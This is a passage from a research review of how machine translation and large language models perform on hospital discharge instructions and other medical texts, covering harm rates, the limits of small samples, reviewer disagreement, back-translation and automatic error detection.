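In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals, although its text was less fluent. It did much worse in the other three languages. The Somali translations were hardly usable, with a mean severity score of 2.43, against 4.47 for the professional versions (lower scores are worse). Since only 8% of the Somali sections scored 4 or 5, the rest must have averaged about 2.2 or 2.3, which means their errors would cause more than minor delays.

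Error rates were also surprisingly high in the professional translations. More than half of the professional Chinese instructions contained an error that the reviewer thought could affect care. Professional translators may make more mistakes than hospitals assume, or the reviewers may have been strict. A score of 3 requires only that an error could delay care, not that it could cause injury. In either case, hospitals can't buy flawless translations, so they can't use them as the standard for judging the software.

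Martos and colleagues warn against comparing languages too closely, because different people scored each one. A severe Chinese reviewer would raise both Chinese figures, so it is safer to compare the two versions within a language. Strictness alone can't explain why the software's rate was seven times the professionals' rate in Somali and three times in Vietnamese, because the professionals' rates in the two languages were similar. The reviewers may also have recognised the software by its clumsy style and marked it more harshly, despite the attempt to hide the source.

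### From a section to a whole document

The same translations look far worse when researchers count documents instead of sections. The rate for Vietnamese machine translation doubles from 41% to 82%. A document counts as faulty if even one of its sections is, and most documents have several. If each section has a probability p of containing an error, and errors occur independently, then for a document with k sections:

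P(at least one faulty section) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Seattle instructions averaged 148 ÷ 34 ≈ 4.4 sections. For the Spanish machine translations, p is about 0.07, and the formula gives 26% of documents with at least one faulty section, close to the observed 24%. It also gives 26% for the professional Spanish translations, but the observed figure was 12%. The professional translations had as many faulty sections as the machine translations, but in four documents instead of eight. The formula also overestimates somewhat because the documents varied in length. With only 34 documents, the difference between four and eight could easily be chance.

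The section rate is better for comparing systems because it depends less on document length, but the document rate better reflects a patient's situation, since the patient takes home the whole text. The longest instructions in Seattle would have filled about 15 sections. Even at the Spanish rate of 7% per section, the formula gives a 65% chance that such a text has at least one clinically impactful error.

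### Tests of large language models

Language models produce consistently good results for Spanish. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with professional translators on 20 sets of personalised pediatric instructions. Three professional translators scored the translations with MQM and preferred the model's version about half the time. The mean scores differed by 1.6 points out of 100.

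Ray and colleagues decided in advance to treat translations as equivalent if their scores differed by no more than 5 points. With MQM's default multipliers, 5 points correspond to 50 penalty points per 1,000 words, which is the penalty for two critical errors. Two translations can therefore count as equivalent even if one contains more dangerous errors than the other.

Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, looked directly for unacceptable translations. They refined their prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on small batches of real discharge instructions, then had it translate 100 others into Spanish. Two physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed the results, and any score of 3 or lower on a five-point scale led to a further check. Only one translation scored that low, because a reviewer objected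 to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The term turned out to be one of several accepted ones, which left no unacceptable translations. The pilot had no professional translations for comparison, but they could hardly have scored much better.

Results in other languages are more mixed. Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, tested 20 standardised instructions in three languages. In Spanish and Portuguese, both systems were comparable to professional translators. In Haitian Creole, ChatGPT, the newer kind of system, was no safer than Google Translate, with potentially clinically significant errors in 33.3% of its translations, compared with 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals'.

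*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of translating 20 of doctors' free-text instructions into six languages. GPT-4o translated them in December 2024, professional translators worked from the originals, and professionals also post-edited GPT-4o's output. Translators, clinicians and family caregivers rated the results. GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its overall quality averaged 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the professionals. It also tended to score below them in Arabic and Chinese, but matched them in Spanish and Bengali.

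Researchers usually class Bengali with Armenian and Somali as a language with too little digital text, yet GPT-4o's Bengali translations scored 3.6 and the professionals' scored 3.5. Chinese has abundant digital text, but machine translations into it are often poor, which may be partly explained by differences in grammar and word order between English and Chinese. The amount of digital text is therefore a rough guide to risk, and a hospital needs results for the particular language it intends to use.

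The choice of system also seems to matter more in some languages than in others. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate. Both were at least 90% accurate per sentence in Spanish and Chinese, and less accurate in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally better, especially in Chinese and Russian. The potential for clinical harm was at most 6%.

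*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tool versions from September 2024. One medical translator per language reviewed four short instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 clearly outscored Google Translate in Albanian, but not in the other two languages. The reviewers found potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese output of Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot, and none in ChatGPT-4's. For example, Google Translate mistranslated "dates" as appointments in an instruction about bleeding in pregnancy.

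ChatGPT-4's translations contained some errors. One Albanian translation dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate", which could leave a pregnant woman unsure whose heartbeat the doctors had checked. The reviewer noted the omission but did not call it harmful.

### Newer models

All these harm rates describe systems from 2024 or earlier. The evidence for models released in late 2025 is encouraging but indirect. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer. Each model translated the leaflets into eight languages and back into English. Software then represented the meaning of each original and back-translation as a list of numbers and measured how similar the two lists were on a scale up to 1.

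Every model averaged more than 0.92. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, without the wide gap found in the 2024 study. This suggests that machine translation into Haitian Creole has improved, although the older study used different texts and human reviewers.

The result does not give a harm rate. The leaflets were carefully edited, unlike a doctor's hurried notes. The leaflets and their professional translations were also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the sentences. Scores changed little in most cases, but Claude's score in Tagalog fell by 6%. More importantly, they acknowledge that such scores can miss an invented dose or an omitted "not".

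A team at the University of Colorado reached the same conclusion by comparing automatic scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish discharge instructions. Lammert (2026) gives one of the team's examples in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. If "take with food" is translated as "do not take with food", most of the words still match and the score may remain acceptable. A model could therefore average 0.98 and still occasionally reverse an instruction.

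No published study seems to have measured harm rates in discharge instructions translated by a model released in 2026. Current models probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o did, but nobody has shown how many of the remaining errors are dangerous.

### Why the results differ

Results conflict most for Chinese. In a San Francisco study, 8% of sentences translated by Google Translate were potentially harmful, while in a Seattle study, 52% of sections translated by Azure contained a clinically impactful error. A conference abstract, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), reported that Google Translate and GPT-4o were no worse than professional translators for Chinese on any of the four usual scales. It covered 53 real instructions, with their spelling mistakes left in.

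Much of the gap between 8% and 52% arises because the San Francisco study counted sentences and the Seattle study counted sections. If a Seattle section contained four sentences, the San Francisco rate for Chinese would imply a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.077)⁴, or about 27%, that a section had at least one harmful sentence. This would reduce the difference between the two Chinese rates from more than sixfold to about twofold. The same conversion raises the San Francisco rate for Spanish from 2% to 9%, close to the 7% in Seattle.

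Different definitions of harm may explain some of the remaining difference. In Seattle, an error counted as harmful if it delayed care, while in San Francisco it counted only if clinicians considered it clinically significant. The San Francisco clinicians also read English back-translations instead of the Chinese text. A human translator has to decide what a garbled sentence means before putting it back into English, and may unintentionally repair it.

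The conference abstract is harder to reconcile with the Seattle study. Its looser margin, 0.5 points on a five-point scale against the 0.2 that Martos and colleagues accepted, does not explain the conflict, because Seattle's Chinese machine translations were 0.95 points worse in meaning and 0.91 worse in severity and would have failed either test. The systems were different, and Azure may have been weaker than GPT-4o and Google Translate. The human translations may also have differed in quality. Those in the abstract came from medical interpreters, who work mainly with speech. If their written Chinese was weaker than that of Seattle's translation company, they would have been easier for the software to match.

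Measured harm rates also depend on the reviewers. In Seattle, 82% of the Vietnamese machine translations and 38% of the professional ones contained a clinically impactful error. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the only Vietnamese reviewer saw 12 machine translations and found none of them harmful. Those texts had at most 109 words, so each offered fewer chances for an error, and the translation systems were different. Still, it seems unlikely that the reviewers in the two studies applied the same standard.

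Brewster and colleagues (2025) used the intraclass correlation to measure how far reviewers agreed when rating the same translations. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 means that about half of the variation in scores comes from something other than differences between the translations. The values ranged from 0.50 for Arabic to 0.77 for Armenian, although the reviewers had practised together beforehand. Agreement may have been highest for Armenian because many of the machine's errors were obvious. Reviewers have more room to differ when translations are good and the remaining errors are subtle.

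Such disagreement matters most when a study counts rare dangerous errors, because a single judgment can decide whether it reports one or none. In the Claude pilot, for example, one reviewer counted one substandard translation in 100, but the count fell to zero after the further check on the translation of "concussion".

The choice of text also affects the results. Standardised instructions have few typing errors and little slang, so a system tested on them will look more accurate than it will be on hurried notes. Most of the Seattle texts were templates, though doctors had given them to patients. Real notes vary between hospitals and departments, so a hospital that wants to know its own risk has to test the system on its own texts.

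### What a count of zero can rule out

Zero harmful errors in 100 translations sounds like proof of safety. How much it proves depends on how rare the errors are. If a system makes a severe error in a proportion p of all texts, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of n texts is

P(no severe errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ

By the rule of three, if a sample of n texts contains no severe errors, the true rate p of texts with severe errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians usually set this upper limit at the value of p that gives a 5% chance of a sample with no severe errors, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

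| Texts without a severe error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 53 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For the Claude pilot, the limit is 3%. If a hospital gave such translations to 5,000 Spanish-speaking patients a year, up to 150 patients receiving an unacceptable one would be consistent with the pilot's results. The true number may well be far lower, perhaps zero, but 100 texts are too few to show that. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, reviewers would need to check 3,000 translations and find none unacceptable, and none of these studies examined that many.

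ChatGPT-4's clean record in Wu and colleagues' test is much weaker evidence. The 12 translations came from only four texts, and a result in Vietnamese is poor evidence about Albanian, so the sample for each language was four. The rule of three is too crude for a sample this small, but the full formula gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 53%, so four clean Albanian translations are compatible with a system that makes harmful errors in half of all texts.

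The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only half, the true rate could be as high as about 6% even when they find none in 100 texts. The sample also has to be random, because a sample of neat, short texts will contain fewer errors than a hospital's daily output.

Researchers can find rare, dangerous errors faster by testing only sentences that contain doses, negations or warnings. In the 2019 study, Chinese translations of sentences about medication were twice as likely to be harmful as the average sentence, and translated greetings were never harmful. The error rate from such a test would not apply to ordinary instructions, but a hospital could use the test to reject a bad system early.

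### Rated harm and actual injury

The studies did not give the test translations to the patients for whom doctors wrote the instructions, so the rates cover translation errors and reviewers' estimates of harm, but not how patients would respond to the errors. Reviewers may overestimate harm, since a patient might ask a daughter about the "test tube" or remember what the nurse said. They may also underestimate it because, unlike the patient, they can see the English.

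*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* reports the nearest thing to a study of outcomes, a randomised trial in London that measured understanding. Healthy adults who spoke Bengali or the related language Sylheti, and little English, received a booklet about cancer treatment in either a professional translation with one error that changed the meaning or a machine translation with 11. Afterwards, only 19 of 121 participants understood the purpose of the treatment, and the type of translation made no difference.

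That could mean the 11 errors were harmless, but the trial gives only weak support for this. When 84% of readers miss the main point, the booklet is probably too difficult in any version, and a better translation is unlikely to help. The errors may also have been in passages unrelated to the question, since a reader who understands the purpose of a treatment can still misread a warning about fever.

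Some researchers want comprehension to become the standard test. The trade publication Slator reports in *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* that a group at Stanford University proposes testing whether patients can identify the safe course of action after reading their instructions. Under the proposal, patients should do at least as well with a machine translation as with a professional one. This test would capture some of what expert ratings miss, including whether readers recognize an absurd error, but it would not measure what patients do at home.

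No published study appears to have tracked injuries or return visits among patients who received machine-translated instructions. One reason may be the number of patients required. If, for example, 10% of patients with professional translations return to hospital within a month and machine translation raises this to 11%, researchers would need about 15,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller trial might be enough for Somali, where the software's errors were so frequent, but few hospitals would agree to hand out translations that their own reviewers had judged unsafe.

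## Whether readers, reviewers and software catch harmful errors

The harm rates for discharge instructions are for machine translations that no one has checked. How many of the errors reach patients depends on who checks the text. The doctor who wrote the English instructions can't read the Somali translation, and the patient who can read it usually can't read the English. A bilingual reviewer can compare the two but may be rushed, and a program can compare them in seconds but may misjudge them.

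### Doctors who cannot read the translation

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 English-speaking physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six real emergency discharge instructions into Chinese. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how dangerous it was. Only 15 of the 28 were adequate, partly because the researchers had picked complex sentences and words with several meanings.

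The physicians went through the sentences twice, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty of them received quality estimation, in which software predicts how good a translation is without using a reference translation. The software labeled each sentence's meaning as consistent with the source, mostly retained, or only partly preserved. The other 35 saw a back-translation, Google Translate's own rendering of the Chinese back into English.

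Mehandru and colleagues scored the decisions by confidence-weighted accuracy. A correct decision adds the confidence rating divided by 5, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and the score is the average over all sentences. The quality estimation group's mean score rose from 11.2% without help to 19.6% with it. The back-translation group's rose from 7.9% to 8.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

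The results for individual sentences favor the other aid. Seven of them show how often each group decided correctly:

| Content of the sentence | Risk of the translation | Back-translation | Quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
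| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting fit | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller causes drowsiness, so no alcohol or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Much of the gap comes from the software's labels. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk. The software labeled two of these as consistent with the source and five as retaining most of the meaning, so only two received the worst label. A sentence can retain most of its meaning and still give the wrong instruction about a drug. Unlike a label, a back-translation gives the doctor some words to compare.

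Back-translation did not improve the overall score because the group using it was more inclined to reject adequate translations, on which the quality estimation group did better. Rejecting more translations catches more errors, but it also withholds good translations from patients. Good translations are far more common in practice than in this experiment. Khoong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in 8% of Chinese sentences, so a check that rejects many good translations would mostly produce needless refusals.

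The physicians were more confident about using quality estimation at work (2.6 out of 5) than back-translation (1.6), even though back-translation was better at exposing dangerous translations. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two. The researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more lenient. The quality estimation software dated from 2021, and newer versions may label dangerous sentences better.

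### What a back-translation can hide

One sentence from the experiment said that the patient "had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". The back-translation said "you lose consciousness after the vein injection", as if the patient fainted after every injection. The tense error was a false alarm, because the Chinese version contains a particle that marks a completed event and only the back-translation lost that meaning. But "injection" reflects a small inaccuracy in the Chinese, since the original meant a line placed in a vein. A doctor who reads only English cannot tell which step introduced which problem.

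Back-translation can also hide an error. Nigatu and colleagues found that Google Translate turned "stool" into the Amharic word for a small chair. Software could correctly translate that word back into English as "stool". The doctor would then see the original request for a stool sample and not know that the patient's version referred to a small chair. The French *replacer*, "put back", could likewise come back as "replace" and hide the mistake that worried the car makers.

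Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) argue in *AskQE* that a good system is unlikely to mask errors when it translates a text back into the source language, and that at worst it adds new errors and makes the check too cautious. This is plausible for a lost "not" or a wrong dose, because nothing in the faulty translation would prompt the software to restore the original. It is less convincing when a source word has two meanings, because a translation that uses the wrong meaning can be correctly translated back to the same word, which hides the error.

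Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested whether it matters if the same model or a different one translates the text back. In 1,550 matched pairs of translations by models from 2025, the average similarity to the original was 0.950 with the same model and 0.949 with a different one, so using the same model did not inflate the scores much on average. However, a different model can still hide an error by translating the Amharic word for "chair" back as "stool".

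Back-translation may reassure people more than it should. Carpuat and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people wrote messages in a language they did not know. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in the result but did not improve the translations.

### People with no training in translation

Many people who pass on a machine translation are neither doctors nor translators. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 Americans who knew little or no Spanish to imagine sending official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbor. Each participant saw 20 translated sentences, half of them safe to share and half in need of review by someone bilingual. The errors were artificial. Participants first decided alone and then again with one of four aids:

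- colored highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish text
- a short explanation of the translation's quality by Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024
- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a table of questions about the text, with answers taken from the English original and from the back-translation

| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
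| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. The highlights helped least, probably because they marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read. Participants abandoned a correct decision most often after seeing the language model's explanations, but rated them just as helpful as the back-translations and the question tables.

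With the question table, the best aid, participants decided correctly whether to share a translation 76.5% of the time. They did worse on bad translations than on good ones, and the test contained equal numbers of each, so they must have been willing to share more than 23.5% of the bad ones.

The person receiving a translation has the opposite problem, because they know the language of the translation but not that of the original. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read a Spanish message with an English translation, judged the translation, and chose which of two photographs showed the place described. They did this four times, and only the second and third translations contained errors.

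Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned each visitor to see one of three kinds of error. The first was awkward English that did not affect the choice of photograph, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. The second changed the meaning but did not affect the choice either. The third changed the meaning in a way that pointed to the wrong photograph. For example, a message that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right photograph showed a floor with letters on it, and the wrong one showed handwritten notes on a wall.

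Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three kinds of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed the awkward English but not the changes of meaning, and those who knew none did not reliably notice any. The last result is odd, because when Xiao and colleagues prepared the material, native English speakers had spotted the awkward sentences from the English alone. Perhaps the visitors attributed the awkwardness to the Spanish message, or did not feel entitled to judge.

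The misleading errors made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong photograph more often, but did not make them significantly less confident. This is dangerous for patients, who will ask a question only if something seems wrong. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish relied on the translations mainly because they had no way to check them, not because they were sure the English was right. If so, telling patients that machine translation makes mistakes will achieve little unless they also have someone to ask.

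After each choice, the visitors learned whether they had been right, and this affected how willing they were to use the translator again. Patients who follow a wrong instruction at home rarely get such feedback. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.90 among visitors who had seen misleading errors, 3.00 among those who had seen harmless changes of meaning, and 2.81 among those who had seen awkward but harmless English. The differences are small, but awkward phrasing seems to have reduced trust at least as much as errors that sent people to the wrong place.

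The museum game had low stakes, and only 36 of the visitors knew Spanish well. Frightened patients may read more or less carefully than museum visitors. People who volunteer for an experiment about translation may also be more alert to errors than most, in which case the study underestimates how often readers miss them.

### Professional post-editors

A post-editor can read both the source and the translation, and American health-care rules require this kind of review for some texts. In the six-language study by Brewster and colleagues, different linguists corrected GPT-4o's translations of 20 discharge instructions and translated the instructions from scratch. The instructions averaged 75 words, and the 42 evaluators did not know how each version had been produced.

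The evaluators preferred the post-edited version in 46.5% of comparisons and the professional translation in 28.4%. Overall quality was higher with post-editing in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish, and similar in Arabic, Chinese and Somali. As the evaluators agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian, small differences deserve little weight. Post-editing also took less than half as long on average:

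| Language | Post-editing (minutes per text) | Translation from scratch (minutes per text) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Average | 7.1 | 16.8 |

These times exclude queues and administration. If a translation takes three days because it waits in a queue, saving ten minutes of a linguist's work reduces the cost but barely speeds up delivery.

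Armenian was the exception. GPT-4o's Armenian was so poor that correcting it took almost as long as translating from scratch, and the small time saving could be due to chance. Editing still raised overall quality from 2.4 out of 5 to 3.9, above the 3.6 of the professional translations.

The Somali figures are harder to explain. GPT-4o did about as badly in Somali as in Armenian, so the editing should have taken a long time too, but it took under four minutes per text. The post-edited texts scored lower than the professional translations for adequacy and fluency, though about the same for risk of harm. Somali was also the only language in which evaluators did not clearly favor the post-edited version (38.3% against 42.5%). The Somali linguist may simply have worked fast, or may have missed errors that they would have caught by reading more slowly. Brewster and colleagues did not count how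 many of GPT-4o's dangerous errors the post-editors corrected or missed, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

### Do reviewers trust fluent text too much?

There is good reason to suspect that professional post-editors miss errors in fluent translations. The museum visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Some annotators in Al Sharou and Specia's study read only the translation and overlooked errors in fluent sentences. But neither group consisted of professional post-editors, who know that fluency can mislead, and there is little direct evidence about them. A translation company could test this by planting known errors, such as a dropped "not", in fluent translations and counting how many its post-editors correct.

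*Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with medical experts. The researchers translated 310 German radiology reports into English with DeepL in January 2026. Eight German radiologists, six of them still in training, compared the translations with the originals, scored them from 1 to 5 and corrected what they thought was wrong. All eight reviewed the same 30 reports, and each of the other 280 went to only one radiologist.

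They rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. Some errors read smoothly and could mislead a doctor. For example, DeepL translated *Mehrsklerosierung*, meaning increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. It also confused one type of toe or finger joint with another and translated changes in the brain's white matter as "medullary" changes.

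The eight radiologists hardly agreed on the scores. Their agreement was 0.078 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 30 shared reports, 18 received a rating of poor or unusable from at least one radiologist, but ten of those received it from only one. If a hospital had assigned one of the eight at random to one of those ten reports, the chance of a poor or unusable rating would have been one in eight. The scores don't show whether that one radiologist was too strict or the other seven too trusting.

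Seibold and colleagues report much better agreement on the corrections. The corrected versions overlapped at 83 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. This score overstates the agreement, because all eight radiologists started from the same DeepL text, and two who changed nothing would have scored 100. Several radiologists often corrected the same phrase independently, which is stronger evidence of agreement. Asking reviewers what they would change is probably more useful than asking them for a mark.

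### Software that looks for critical errors

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is overall, while critical error detection checks whether a translated sentence changes the meaning of the source in a way that matters. The researchers who build critical error detection software use lists of critical errors as a guide, but the program only has to label each translation "error" or "no error".

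Four results are possible, and a table called a confusion matrix counts them. The software can flag a real error, miss one, flag a sound translation (a false alarm) or let a sound one pass. Two proportions matter most. Recall is the share of real errors that the software flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. Researchers often combine them into a single figure, F1, which is high only if both are:

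F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* tested language models on three English–German collections. In the largest, 951 of 17,280 translations contained a critical error, about 5.5%. GPT-4o, with only a short instruction and no examples, reached an F1 of 0.52 for the errors and 0.94 for the sound translations. Working backwards from the published scores gives roughly this matrix:

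| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| No critical error | 1,680 | 14,650 | 16,330 |

GPT-4o therefore caught about 96% of the errors, but only 35% of its approximately 2,590 alarms were real. Poor precision held its F1 to 0.52, but its recall was very good, and recall matters more for a safety check.

Training on about 170,000 labeled examples improved the results considerably, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, reached an F1 of 0.91 for errors in the same collection. The same trained model scored only 0.65 on an older collection with subtler changes of meaning. In a third collection, made up partly of artificial errors, nearly every large model scored above 0.9 without training. A detector's score therefore depends heavily on how obvious the errors are, and a hospital can't assume that a model able to find artificial errors will also find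 the ones its own translation system makes. None of the three collections includes low-resource languages, where harmful errors are most common.

### When errors are rare

The number of false alarms depends mainly on how many sound translations the software reads. Let e be the share of sentences with a critical error, r the recall, and f the share of sound sentences that the software wrongly flags. Then:

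precision = e × r ÷ (e × r + (1 − e) × f)

In the matrix, r is about 0.96 and f about 0.10. Suppose both stay the same while errors become rarer. For 10,000 sentences, the software would produce:

| Sentences with a critical error | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,800 | 200 | 500 | 91% |
| 8% | 768 | 32 | 920 | 45% |
| 2% | 192 | 8 | 980 | 16% |
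| 0.1% | about 10 | fewer than 1 | 999 | 1% |

Khoong and colleagues found that 8% of the sentences in Google's Chinese translations and 2% in its Spanish translations were potentially harmful. On a balanced test, 91% of the detector's alarms are real, but on the Spanish sentences five in six are false. Better translation systems raise the share of false alarms because they make fewer errors. If only one sentence in 1,000 contains a critical error, 99 alarms in 100 are false, even though the detector is as good as before.

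This can still work well for a clinic with a bilingual reviewer. In the Spanish case, the reviewer reads 1,172 flagged sentences instead of 10,000, and the software misses only 8 of 200 errors. But the reviewer gets used to false alarms and may start to dismiss real ones. A reviewer who dismisses one real alarm in four lets another 48 errors through, six times as many as the software missed. Estimates of how well software and reviewer work together need to include these errors.

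A clinic without a bilingual reviewer can only rephrase a flagged sentence, leave it out or wait for a professional translation. If false alarms occur independently on one in ten correctly translated sentences, a flawless discharge sheet of 30 sentences has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of at least one false alarm. A clinic that held back every sheet with an alarm would therefore hold back nearly all its sheets.

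On the largest English–German collection, the trained GPT-4o-mini catches 91% of errors and wrongly flags only about 0.5% of sound sentences, assuming it misses as many errors as it raises false alarms. If it performed the same on medical Spanish, with errors in 2% of sentences, its alarms would be much more reliable, with nearly 80% of them real, but it would miss 18 errors in 200 instead of 8. Whether that is an improvement depends on who deals with the alarms and how bad the missed errors are.

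Real medical reports have been a harder test. Seibold and colleagues checked whether software could pick out the reports that their radiologists had rated poor or unusable. They measured the probability that a method would rank a report that needed review above one that didn't, so a score of 0.5 is equal to chance. When one low rating was enough to mark a report as needing review, the automatic methods scored between 0.51 and 0.65, and none was clearly better than chance. The methods included two language models from 2025 used as judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

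When a low rating counted only if at least two radiologists gave one, Claude scored 0.79 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.77. Only eight of the 30 reports met that condition, so the true figures could be close to 0.6 or above 0.9. The stricter condition probably removed reports that one harsh radiologist had marked down for style. But it would also remove a report with a dangerous error that only one radiologist noticed, and such errors are the main reason for having a second check.

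Automatic measures of average quality are even less suited to catching harmful errors. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics* compared AI translations of a widely used health questionnaire with the official versions. The services' average scores were statistically comparable, but each had between 85 and 92 unusually poor results. In French, for example, the heading "Self-care", which refers to washing and dressing, became "self-administered medical care". The statements below it were often correct, so a reader might work out the meaning, but the average scores don't show the mistake or whether the surrounding text makes up for it.

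### Pointing to the doubtful passage

A reviewer cannot tell from a label on a whole report which passages to check, so Seibold and colleagues trained a model to predict which passages a radiologist would correct. Its training data were the 280 reports that had one reviewer each and artificial errors such as swapped sides of the body, lost negations and changed numbers. On the 30 shared reports, it scored 0.73 at picking out passages that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed. The researchers regard it as a research tool for deciding what to read first, and have not tested whether it saves time or prevents mistakes.

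Question-answering checks locate the problem in a way that people without the target language can understand. Ki and colleagues' AskQE, the method behind the question table in the sharing experiment, works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a second program discards any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. A language model writes questions about the remaining facts.
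3. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the target text.
4. Software compares the answers, and a mismatch suggests an error.

For the pump warning, one question might be "Should the infusion set be connected to the body while you fill the tube?" The answer is "no" according to the original and "yes" according to a translation that omits the "not". A nurse who sees both answers can tell what the error is and why it matters, but could not tell either from a quality score of 0.7.

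Ki and colleagues tested AskQE on biomedical translations with real machine errors that professional translators had marked. They simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on its score. Decisions based on AskQE matched the professionals' verdicts in 75.75% of cases, compared with 68.85% for a measure of similarity between the source and the back-translation, and about 64% for a leading quality estimation system. These percentages depend on how many of the translations deserve acceptance. If three-quarters did, a program that accepted everything would be right 75% of the time.

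The scores only weakly separate good translations from bad ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, translations with nothing worse than a neutral remark averaged 0.736 for matching answers, and those with a critical error averaged 0.688. With averages this close, many dangerous translations must score higher than harmless ones. The answers are therefore more useful to a person than the score. The sharing experiment supports this, since participants who saw the questions and answers did better than those with any other aid, although the experiment used artificial errors.

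AskQE can also miss an error when none of its questions cover it. It generated only about 3.4 questions per passage, so a sentence about an antibiotic might prompt questions about the dose and the number of days but none about taking it with food. A hospital could reduce that risk by adding fixed questions for every medicine, such as how much to take, how often, and when to stop. Fixed questions would not solve the problem of ambiguous words. If "stool", meaning a sample, is translated into Amharic as a chair and then back into English as "stool", the question "What should the patient bring?" gets the same answer from the original and the back-translation.

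## Police searches, an arrest and asylum papers translated by machine

Like the doctors who had to approve Chinese discharge instructions, a police officer who questions a driver through a translation app cannot read what the other person sees. A wrong dose injures a patient whether or not anyone can prove it, but a wrong question from the police can deprive someone of a legal right. A court then has to decide what the words on the screen were, what the person understood, and which side the ruling should favour if nobody knows.

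The best-documented cases come from traffic stops in the United States. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a search without a warrant counts as unreasonable unless it falls under a recognized exception, such as consent. If no exception applies, the driver can ask a judge to suppress the evidence, which would bar the prosecution from using it at trial.

### "Can I search the car?"

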